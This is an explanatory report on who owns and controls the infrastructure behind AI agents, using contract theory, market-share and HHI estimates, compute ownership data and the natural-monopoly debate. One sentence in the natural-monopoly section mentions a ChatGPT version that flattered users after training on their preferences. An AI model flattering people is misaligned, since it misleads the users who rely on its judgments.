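# Who owns the work of AI agents, and whether that ownership could concentrate power

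## What it means to own or control the work of AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as web browsers and payment services, with little supervision. People, firms and governments give them work they would otherwise do themselves or hire someone to do. The agents run on chips, models and software owned by a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether owning these could give the companies unusual economic or political power. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "own" can mean receiving the money an agent earns, having the right to decide what it does, or having power over the people who depend on it.

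### One purchase and the companies behind it

Suppose a four-person firm in Rotterdam imports kitchenware and wants 5,000 bamboo cutting boards before spring, at no more than $3 each. The owner types the request into an app. An agent breaks the goal into steps, searches supplier listings, writes to twenty factories, compares their quotes, bargains with the best three and prepares an order. The owner approves the order and the payment goes out.

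Something close to this is already on sale. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) described a sourcing agent from Alibaba.com, a Chinese-owned marketplace for trade between businesses. The buyer enters a target price, specifications and a lead time. The agent then contacts several suppliers at once through the marketplace's messaging system, follows up on unanswered requests day and night, and cites the best terms from one supplier when it bargains with the others. The buyer must still approve the price, terms and purchase order, and confirm the payment.

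Agent infrastructure is everything such a task passes through. Five kinds of company supply it, and each has some means to see, price, steer or stop the purchase:

| Layer | See | Price | Steer | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App where the importer types | The request and the final offers | Subscription or commission | Default settings; the order in which offers appear | Close the account |
| Agent platform, which starts the agent and connects it to tools | Every message, quote and tool call | Fee per user or per task | Choice of model and tools; rules on when the agent must ask | Pause the run or withdraw permissions |
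| Model developer | The text that reaches the model at each step, if the developer hosts it | Fee per unit of text | Training, hidden instructions, updates | Refuse a request, suspend a customer, retire the model |
| Owner of the chips and data centers | How much computing the task uses; its content only where contract and encryption allow | Rent for computing time | Little beyond speed and priority | Cut off capacity |
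| Connection and payment services | Who deals with whom, and for how much | Fee per transaction | Rules on which agents and sellers may connect | Decline the connection or the payment |

The importer makes the final choice, but only among the offers the agent shows. If the agent dropped seventeen of the twenty factories, the importer approved one of three offers and never saw the rest. Routing means deciding which model, tool or seller gets a delegated task, and it happens mostly in the middle layers. Alibaba runs the agent, the messaging system and the marketplace. It also sells suppliers higher placement in the marketplace's search results, and a buyer can't easily check whether paid placement affects the agent's shortlist.

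More often the layers belong to different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, by contrast runs its agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of their design to its business customers. As a result, neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls the agent or can see everything the other has contributed. No company in the index had much control over the outside tools and websites its agents use.

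Users' control over agents varies by product. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop a run. They found none for four agents that act autonomously, and some business platforms let customers stop all agents at once but not individual ones. Twelve agents either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they hit a limit. A firm can therefore direct an agent and still see less of its work than the platform's operator does.

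### Agents, delegation and general-purpose technology

Definitions of an agent vary by field, and Staufer and colleagues used four tests for inclusion. The system must do most of a task without the user's input. It must break a high-level goal into smaller ones, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things in the outside world. It must also handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. The cutting-board agent passes all four tests, while a chatbot that only recommends suppliers fails the third.

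*AI agents can talk, but can they actually do the work?* (Zhang, 2026), by the president of Alibaba.com, divides an agent differently, into a model that reasons, a "harness" of software that gives the model tools and memory, and context that defines a good outcome in a given trade. Each part can have a different owner. The importer could rent an excellent model from anyone, but Alibaba's 27 years of trading records would be harder to get.

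*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that responsibility and accountability must be assigned along with that authority. They also advise tighter limits on irreversible steps. Alibaba divides the work in roughly this way, with the agent drafting and negotiating and a human releasing the money.

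Instructions always leave gaps. The importer in Rotterdam, for example, said nothing about deposits, packaging or how the factory treats its workers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this to the problem in contract law and economics that no contract can cover every eventuality. A human buyer fills the gaps with common sense and professional norms. The developer's training has already settled much of how an agent will fill them, and the importer may not find out what the agent did until the boards arrive.

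Computer scientists who work on digital identity use "ownership" differently. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes a scheme for giving agents verifiable identities, defines the owner as the human who answers for the agent, and delegation as a temporary permission. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. By that definition, the importer owns the sourcing agent, although every asset that makes it work belongs to somebody else. Hadfield and Koh consider a similar rule, which would require each agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company legally accountable for all its actions. They worry that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. The party that answers for an agent could easily be different from the party that controls it.

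A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses and that keeps changing what the economy can do. The term goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1992 paper *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau restate their three criteria: the technology spreads to most sectors, it gets better and cheaper over time, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Steam and electricity are the standard examples.

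Agents plausibly qualify as a general-purpose technology, though the evidence is stronger for some criteria than for others. On spread, Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, but experimenting is much less than relying on them. Agents' improvement is hard to dispute. On invention, Staufer and colleagues point to agents' contributions to research in chemistry, materials science and other fields. The label matters for power because a company that controls a general-purpose technology would affect customers in nearly every industry, while one that controls a narrow technology can put pressure on only one. But wide use also attracts rival suppliers and government attention, so the label alone doesn't determine who ends up with power.

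### Why agents resemble a workforce

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that agents differ from earlier technologies to which people had unequal access because they do something closer to adding workers. A spreadsheet, by comparison, only makes an existing accountant faster. They group the inequalities that could follow into three categories: availability, quality and quantity.

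Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. The agent has to be legal and on sale in the user's country, and the infrastructure to run it has to exist there. The user has to be able to afford it, operate it and find it in a language they speak. Access to a model is easier to get than access to an agent. Sharp and colleagues note that the software that turns a model into a working agent is complex and comes from few providers.

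An agent's quality includes the intelligence of its underlying model, its speed, its reliability, its ability to use outside tools and data, and its disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. These properties can change independently. For example, intelligence may become cheap as costs fall, while the owners of databases and software keep access to them expensive. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, tool use because an agent without it can only advise, not act.

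Quantity is the number of agents a user can run. A user with twenty agents can bargain with twenty factories in the same hour. The gains level off as a user adds near-identical agents, because their work tends to overlap. Groups of agents with different models, tools or roles do better, and several less advanced agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent.

The workforce comparison is apt for two reasons. First, a user who can run agents in parallel is directing labor, and the scale depends more on budget than on hiring. Second, agents can negotiate with each other. If the factory also has an agent, the price of the cutting boards may depend on whose agent is better, whereas two firms never competed this way through their spreadsheets. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few alternatives will rely on their agents most and suffer most when the service fails or gets worse.

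The comparison between agents and a workforce has limits, and some of the people who make it sell agents. Alibaba International (2026) launched its business agents as a ready-made "taskforce". Zhang quotes the founder of a one-person oral-care company in Los Angeles, who feels that "there are ten of me". Yet when Zhang's colleagues tested agents on 107 tasks from real e-commerce, the best model completed 61.7% of them. Agents missed signs of payment fraud deep in long email threads and had trouble with after-sales disputes in which the documents conflicted. No model led in every category. Zhang also warns that when thousands of businesses use similar agents, they may all make the same mistake at once, a danger that exists to a lesser degree with a human workforce.

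### Income, control and power

The phrase "owning agent labor" covers three different things. The first is a right to income, which is a claim on what the work earns after costs. The second is residual control, which is the right to decide how to use an asset wherever contract and law leave the matter open. The third is power over other people, which is the ability to make decisions that they have to live with. A Victorian mill owner might have had all three, which is perhaps why people used the single word "owning" for them.

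The idea of residual control comes from Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. The book sells well and the publisher wants a second run, which the contract doesn't cover. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print it and can set the price accordingly. Grossman and Hart define ownership as this right to decide. An essay on Hart in ProMarket credits the pair with finding a source of power that mainstream economic theory had left out, though political scientists and Marxists had always discussed it.

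In his published Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) shows how the right turns into bargaining power. A power plant builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine may deliver high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but costlier to burn, and demand a high price to switch to low-ash coal. The plant can't change suppliers because hauling coal from another mine is too expensive. Economists call this problem hold-up. The plant could have avoided it by buying the mine, or by building at an equal distance from several mines and accepting higher transport costs.

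An importer that builds its purchasing around one agent provider is in much the same position as the plant. The contract may fix a price per unit of text but not specify how the next version of the model will behave, how long the current one will remain on sale, or what the provider does with the record of past negotiations. Grossman and Hart observe that an insurance salesperson who owns the list of clients is in a far stronger position than one whose employer owns it, even if both earn the same commission. If the platform holds the importer's supplier history and the importer cannot take it elsewhere, the importer is in the weaker position, like the salesperson whose employer owns the list.

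Hart also observes that buying the mine does the power plant little good if the mine's manager is irreplaceable, because the manager can threaten to leave and ask for an enormous raise. A person's skill stays with that person, but an agent's skill is stored in model files, software and records, all of which somebody can own, copy or withhold. A company with a hundred human buyers depends on people who each have a little leverage because they can resign. If it uses a hundred agents instead, it depends on whoever has residual control of the model. By this reasoning, ownership of assets matters more when agents do the work than when employees do it.

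Residual control does not always bring power. According to a VoxEU essay on Hart's work, the freedom to shop around is worth more than owning the asset when contracts leave little open and neither side has invested in the particular relationship. If the importer can move to another agent in an afternoon, the provider's right to change the model gives it little power, because a change the importer dislikes would probably lose the provider a customer.

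Power is outsized when the people it affects cannot leave, contest the decision or remove whoever makes it. Having one of these checks is often enough to prevent that. Diners cannot dismiss a restaurant's owner, but they can eat elsewhere, and households that cannot easily leave their water company can complain to a regulator. A right that exists on paper but is too burdensome to use does not count as a check. Market power, a firm's ability to keep prices high or terms poor without losing its customers, weakens only the ability to leave. Power is concentrated when a few people make decisions that bind many, with little check on them.

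A provider can shape what its customers do if leaving would be very difficult for them, even though they could leave. This is market power. Outsized power is a stricter term for situations in which neither the threat of customers leaving nor anything else would restrain the provider. It does not depend on how the holder behaves, so even a considerate owner has outsized power if nobody can leave, challenge or dismiss them.

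### Four cases

A firm that rents 10,000 agents from one provider sets their goals and keeps whatever profit their work brings in after paying the provider, but the provider keeps residual control of the model. Renting through a cloud company may add a second supplier without removing the first. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of its models on Amazon's service, under Anthropic's own terms. Suspending one account might halt the firm's work, whereas it would take a strike to halt the work of 10,000 employees.

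Whether the provider has outsized power over a firm depends on how hard it would be for the firm to switch, and the number of agents it uses is a poor measure of that. Staufer and colleagues warn that reliance on a few model families exposes agents to price changes, outages and declines in safety. However, nine of the 30 products in their index let the customer choose among models from different providers. That makes it easier to switch models, but it may not help the firm move records and permissions that are stuck on the platform. The firm also has power of its own. A small factory that has to negotiate with thousands of the firm's agents is at much the same disadvantage whoever owns them.

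If the same firm runs its 10,000 agents on its own servers with an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, no outside developer can change or withdraw the firm's copy. The firm also decides what to log and when to update, so it has residual control of the model, within the license. It still has to buy chips, and its agents still need websites, marketplaces and banks that can refuse them. Sharp and colleagues point out that open release shifts the bottleneck to computing capacity and engineering skill, which favors those who already have both. They regard neither open nor hosted models as inherently fairer.

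This arrangement could become common if computing keeps getting cheaper. MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* quotes Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab, who compares the present to the age of mainframes and expects something like the personal computer to follow. The second case changes the balance of power between the firm and the model's developer. It changes nothing for the small factory negotiating with the firm, or for employees whose work the agents take over, because the firm's contract with its provider never protected them.

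A small shareholder in a listed AI company is in nearly the opposite position, with a claim on the income and almost no control. Grossman and Hart describe shareholders as having control as a group and delegating it to a board of directors. Hart explains that investors want votes because no contract can list every way a manager might waste or divert their money. But someone with fifty shares out of a billion cannot affect the result of a vote, or see, price, steer or stop any delegated task. The shareholder can sell at any time, which lets them leave as an investor but doesn't help them as a worker or customer affected by the company's decisions. Wide share ownership could therefore spread the income from agents without changing who has control.

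The last case is a government that owns no part of the infrastructure but can order a developer to withdraw a model, as the US Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership allows for this, because it gives an owner every right over an asset except those the owner has given away or a government or other party has taken by force. The government earns nothing from the agents and does not direct their work, but it can stop them, and the threat of doing so may give it a say in how the developer tests or sells the next model.

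The checks on such a government are nearly the opposite of those on a private provider. Citizens of a democracy can challenge an order in court and vote out the people who gave it, though they can hardly leave their state. A provider's customers have no vote over its directors but may be able to switch to another provider. If an order from Washington stops the Rotterdam importer's agents, the importer has no vote there and probably no standing in an American court. Its only recourse is another provider, if one is good enough and beyond the order's reach.

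## How concentrated the supply of agents is today

A customer who dislikes one provider's terms can leave only if there is another provider to switch to. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and hundreds of tiny firms score close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while ten firms with 5% each add a total of 250.

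American antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from 2023, a market that scores above 1,800 is "highly concentrated", and the agencies presume that a merger in such a market is illegal if it adds more than 100 points, though the merging companies can try to rebut this. The second Trump administration has kept the guideline, according to The Global Legal Post's *Merger control under the second Trump administration* (2026). The threshold applies to mergers, so a company that pushes a market past it by winning customers hasn't broken any rule.

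### Spending on models

Businesses that build their own agents usually buy access to a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the model and get a reply. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates how they divide this spending. In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), published in November, it put Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

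The remaining 5% adds almost nothing to the index if it is split among many small firms, and 25 points if it all belongs to one, so the index is between about 4,070 and 4,090, more than twice the threshold. The previous year's shares of 40%, 27% and 21% give an index of 2,770, or 2,914 if a single firm had the other 12%. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which fell from about three and a half to about two and a half in a year. Anthropic's growth explains the change, since its squared share rose by 1,425 points, while OpenAI's rose by 232 and Google's fell by 360.

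Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its figures are worth comparing with another source. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z whose respondents were looking ahead to 2026, put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models at about 56%. Menlo put it at 27% at around that time. The two firms asked different companies and may have counted different things as spending, but the gap is very large. Although the surveys disagree about which company leads, both imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index far above 1,800. In a16z's survey, OpenAI's share alone contributes 56², or 3,136.

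Company revenue is another possible measure. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion a few weeks earlier. These totals include consumer subscriptions, and the two companies have counted sales through cloud companies differently. When a cloud company resells Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Before 2026, OpenAI counted only a fifth of what Microsoft earned from hosting OpenAI's models.

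### Chips and data centers

Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of the computers that their models run on, mainly from cloud companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch measures compute in "H100-equivalents", converting each chip to a number of Nvidia's H100 chips by comparing their peak speeds. It does not count every chip owner, and it credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns it.

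Five companies share the 71%, so ownership is less concentrated than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google at about 25% of the world total, and Epoch AI puts Meta at roughly 10%, which leaves about 35% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. If those three were the same size and every other owner were tiny, the HHI would be about 1,150. A very uneven split could add a few hundred points, but the HHI would still be below the threshold. However, a developer that needs to rent chips has fewer than five full suppliers to choose from, because Meta has no cloud business and the other four keep some of their chips for themselves.

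The supply of the chips is much more concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents, about 65% of the roughly 20 million sold by all chipmakers. That share alone adds over 4,200 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chip supply. These totals are cumulative, so they are weak evidence of whether Nvidia's lead is growing or shrinking.

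The companies that use the most compute are also different from those that own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimated how much five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The last column divides its median estimates by the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks were probably running at the time:

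| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together they used about 38%. If new chips take longer to install than Epoch AI assumes, only about 12 million were running and their combined share is closer to half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists the likely users of the rest, including smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and the systems that choose ads and posts on social media.

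These shares are a year old, and the leaders' compute has been growing faster than the total. In a hypothetical case from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic rents some of its compute from competitors. It rents from Google, and this year it agreed to rent an entire data center from SpaceX, whose AI division, SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models.

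### Customers and agent platforms

Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, can see which AI companies its customers pay. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's figure had risen 2.2 percentage points in a month, so a third supplier can still gain customers quickly.

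These percentages can't be used to calculate an HHI because they overlap. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or half of those that pay for AI, must have paid both. That is encouraging for anyone worried about dependence on one provider. However, Ramp's data leaves out large enterprises that manage their spending elsewhere, and a firm with two subscriptions may still run all its important work on one of them.

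VentureBeat measured this more directly in August 2026 by asking companies with at least 100 employees which agent platform was their primary one. Of the 162 that named one, 53 (33%) chose OpenAI's, 39 (24%) Google's and 18 (11%) Anthropic's (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The HHI for those answers is between about 1,770 and 2,120, depending on how the remaining third divides, so the market could be above or below the threshold. The respondents chose to take part, and most of them came from mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. Even in a random sample of this size, a gap of 14 companies between first and second place could easily be chance. The leader was Microsoft in the spring, Anthropic in June and Microsoft again in July, but Marshall doesn't treat these changes as a trend because the sample changed too.

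If the survey is roughly right, Anthropic is much stronger in selling model access than in platforms. A company could therefore depend on Anthropic's model while using software from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft to direct it.

The leading suppliers of apps vary by type of work. By Menlo's figures, AI developers' own coding agents took in $24 billion of the $34 billion that businesses spent on coding apps. Established software companies took in 91% of spending on apps for IT departments and 68% of spending on apps for human resources.

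### Open-weight models and the trouble with tokens

According to Menlo, open-weight models account for 19% of enterprise usage and 4% of spending. If both percentages describe the same customers, a unit of usage on other models costs between five and six times as much on average. The gap is larger on a service from the web-hosting company Vercel that gives developers access to many models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open-weight models handled 29% of the text there in June 2026 for less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic's models handled 32% of the text for 61% of the spending, so they cost about fourteen times as much per unit of text as open-weight models.

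Open-weight models are cheap mainly because any company with suitable chips can host them, so no host can charge much more than its rivals. Customers also tend to keep expensive models for the hardest work. But some of the gap comes from how analysts count. A firm that runs a model on its own servers pays for chips and electricity, which don't look like spending on a model. Menlo Ventures (2025) also excluded payments to model-hosting companies from its 2025 total, and much open-weight spending would appear in those payments.

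The 4% is the better guide to income, because the developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, receive little of what businesses pay for AI. That leaves them less revenue to spend on the next model. The 19% is the better guide to residual control, because it approximates how much work runs on models that no developer can withdraw or change remotely. A company that hosts such a model can still raise its price or close an account, but the customer can take the same model to another host. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI can do this only where the developer allows it. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of businesses on Ramp that pay for AI paid a hosting platform for open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January.

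Customers don't choose models on price alone. Researchers quoted by MIT Sloan calculated that users of OpenRouter, another service that connects developers to many models, could cut their costs by more than 70% by switching to open models that also score higher on benchmarks. Most users haven't switched, perhaps because they distrust the benchmarks or find switching more trouble than the savings are worth.

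Such figures often measure usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and that most developers charge by. Tokens are a poor measure of work. Suppose two agents buy the Rotterdam importer's cutting boards at the same price. One rereads its whole correspondence with all twenty factories before every message, and the other keeps a one-page summary. They have done the same work, but the first may have used ten times as many tokens. An agent that fails and tries again also uses more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try. Menlo reports that agents now account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, but that doesn't mean they do 80% of the useful work there.

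Measuring shares by spending corrects for some of this, since customers presumably pay more for tokens that are worth more to them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has about 12% of the tokens on OpenRouter and roughly half of the spending. But prices can change quickly. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell 21% in one month, so a developer's share of spending can shrink while its agents do as much work as before. Counting finished tasks, weighted by how long each would take a person, would be better than either measure, but nobody publishes market shares that way.

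### Work and dependence that the figures miss

AI companies are also heavy users of their own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a human. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model access a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Running time isn't the same as output, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't sell this work, so market share figures don't include it. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the company's compute in 2025 went to research and development. An AI company could therefore lose customers and market share while the amount of agent labor it directs for its own purposes keeps growing.

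Ramp, Menlo and VentureBeat also leave out government use. All three study businesses, and none reports how much agent work ministries, armies or police forces buy, or from whom.

Even an HHI of 4,000 gives the leading firm little power if customers can switch easily, and the difficulty of switching is the hardest gap to fill. In mid-2025, Menlo found that 11% of teams had changed model providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had done neither, according to the National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. The teams that stayed may have been satisfied, or they may have found it too hard to leave. Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% while total enterprise spending on AI grew more than fivefold. New money going to other providers could account for the whole fall, so it doesn't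 show that customers leave easily. In Marshall's survey, 28% of companies said their main concern about letting a model provider run their agents was inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% named lock-in. These answers record concerns, so measuring dependence properly would still require finding out how many weeks and how much money a firm needs to move its agents, with their records and permissions, to another provider.

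## Is supplying AI agents a natural monopoly?

A concentrated market can open up again if new suppliers can enter it cheaply. That is hard in a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can supply at lower cost than two or more could. Let C(Q) be the cost of supplying a quantity Q, and suppose that two firms would split the quantity into Q1 and Q2. The market is a natural monopoly if, for every such split,

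C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and each task its agents carry out costs another $1 in computing. One firm can supply a billion tasks for $2 billion, or $2 per task. Two firms that each train a model and do half the tasks will spend $3 billion, or $3 per task. If customers see no difference between the models, each firm also gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $1. Neither would then recover what it spent on training, so the two would find it hard to coexist.

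If customers want 100 billion tasks, one firm spends $101 billion and two spend $102 billion between them. One firm is still cheaper, but a second adds only 1% to the total, and customers might gladly pay that to have a choice. In practice, the size of the training cost relative to demand matters more than whether the market meets the definition of a natural monopoly.

The cost of training a model favors a single firm because a developer pays it once and can then copy the model into every data center it uses. The cost of building data centers is also large, but it doesn't favor a single firm in this way. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of building a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion, and two of them cost about the same in total whether one firm builds both or two firms build one each.

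Network effects can also produce a monopoly, through demand rather than cost. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A social network with 10 members has 45 possible pairs of friends, and one with 20 members has 190, so newcomers tend to join whichever network is already largest. Agents have little of this direct effect. The importer in Rotterdam gains nothing when a bakery signs up for the same agent, unless the developer learns from the bakery's use and improves the agent for everyone, which economists call a data feedback loop.

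### Training costs, user data and scarce chips

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that AI has the costs and feedback loop typical of a monopoly. Training a large general model is so expensive that few companies can attempt it, while answering one more query is cheap. They conclude that many fields may have room for only one or a few such models.

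Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, add that the barrier is rising. They cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If training costs triple each year and the market stays the same size, a market that can pay for nine developers this year can pay for three next year and one the year after. They call this a "growing force towards natural monopoly". But the market is also growing, because better models can do more kinds of work, and Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

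Narechania and Sitaraman expect the first successful product to collect the most recent and relevant data from its customers. The developer uses the data to improve the product, which attracts more customers and brings in more data, until its lead may become "insurmountable". Other sources of data are closing. Korinek and Vipra cite a study in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Such blocking favors companies such as Google that already have large stores of data. But Korinek and Vipra give less weight to user feedback than Narechania and Sitaraman do. It isn't the main source of improvement in models, and the economist Joshua Gans has shown that a company with less data can catch up if each extra batch is worth sufficiently less than the one before.

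Compute is scarce as well as expensive. Researchers like to work where they can run large experiments, so a new company has to find chips and also pay a premium to hire people away from the leaders. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models solve this problem, because a company that uses one to serve many customers will probably still have to rent compute from a dominant cloud provider.

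Fierce competition today wouldn't disprove the natural monopoly theory. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms went through years of new entry and heavy losses before most competitors gave up and the survivors raised their profits. But this market is hard to forecast, as their own work shows. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found a strong tendency toward natural monopoly at a time when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outranked the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra had adopted a more cautious view.

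### The case that followers can keep up

The philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2026) reject the monopoly theory in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*. They argue that training the world's best model is expensive but that matching it about six months later is cheap. First, better methods reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality. The essay cites an Epoch AI estimate that this cost halves every eight months. Second, quality rises slowly with compute, so a developer can spend far less and still come close.

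The second reason matters more than the first. At that rate of decline, a model that cost $1 billion to train would still cost about $600 million six months later and $125 million after two years. But suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute removes a fifth of a model's errors. A developer that spends a tenth as much would then get a model that makes 25% more errors, and many customers would accept that for a much lower price.

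Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research that made the training run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too, and that anyone can now reuse DeepSeek's methods. Sitaraman also acknowledges in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that DeepSeek matched or beat the American companies with a fraction of their resources.

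Goldstein and Salib also say that training costs are small relative to demand. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, when OpenAI was spending something like $5 billion on answering users and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Their comparison of a developer to a ping-pong ball factory is less convincing. Once the factory reaches capacity, they argue, a competitor may be able to expand as cheaply as the factory's owner. But a developer that runs out of capacity needs only more chips, while its competitor also needs a model.

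Goldstein and Salib argue that user data is close to irrelevant because of how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The problems can come from mathematics, where software can check the answer, or from a simulated workplace. The two also argue that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as happened with a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT that flattered people.

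Narechania and Sitaraman named reinforcement learning as one of the methods that would make user data valuable. Their view and Goldstein and Salib's could each be right for different tasks. A coding agent can learn from a simulation whether its program runs, but a simulation may not accurately predict how a real factory responds to a low offer for cutting boards. Goldstein and Salib concede that physical trades such as an electrician's might require learning from real work. A developer also has to pay to build simulations, and for the compute to run them, before it sells anything. Reinforcement learning may therefore weaken the argument from network effects but strengthen the one from fixed costs.

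### Whether to act now or wait

Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib think the best response might be "nothing, at least for now". They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work implies that innovation is greatest under moderate competition. A company with no competitors has little reason to improve, but one whose competitors copy everything immediately can't recover the cost of improving. A lead of several months could be a good compromise because it works like a very short patent. The leader earns high profits until followers catch up, and must then produce something better.

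They are most opposed to utility-style regulation, in which a government accepts a single supplier and sets its prices and quality standards. They argue that no one knows which research will succeed, so a regulator would have to guess, whereas several companies could each try a different approach. Their advice concerns only market power. They support regulating AI's dangers and spreading its gains widely.

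Narechania and Sitaraman had argued against waiting. When a technology is new, governments know too little about it to regulate with confidence, and by the time they know more, the industry may have enough political influence to block regulation. They also think antitrust cases come too late, because courts act after the harm and may be unable to undo it. The disagreement depends largely on whether a lead shrinks without intervention. A government that waits loses little if followers always catch up within months, but it may miss its best chance to act if having a lead helps a company extend it.

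### Falling prices, steady followers and rising costs

The price of using AI has fallen quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, Roodman (2026) found that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The pace depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. Roodman's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, which are quite different from weeks of purchasing or bookkeeping.

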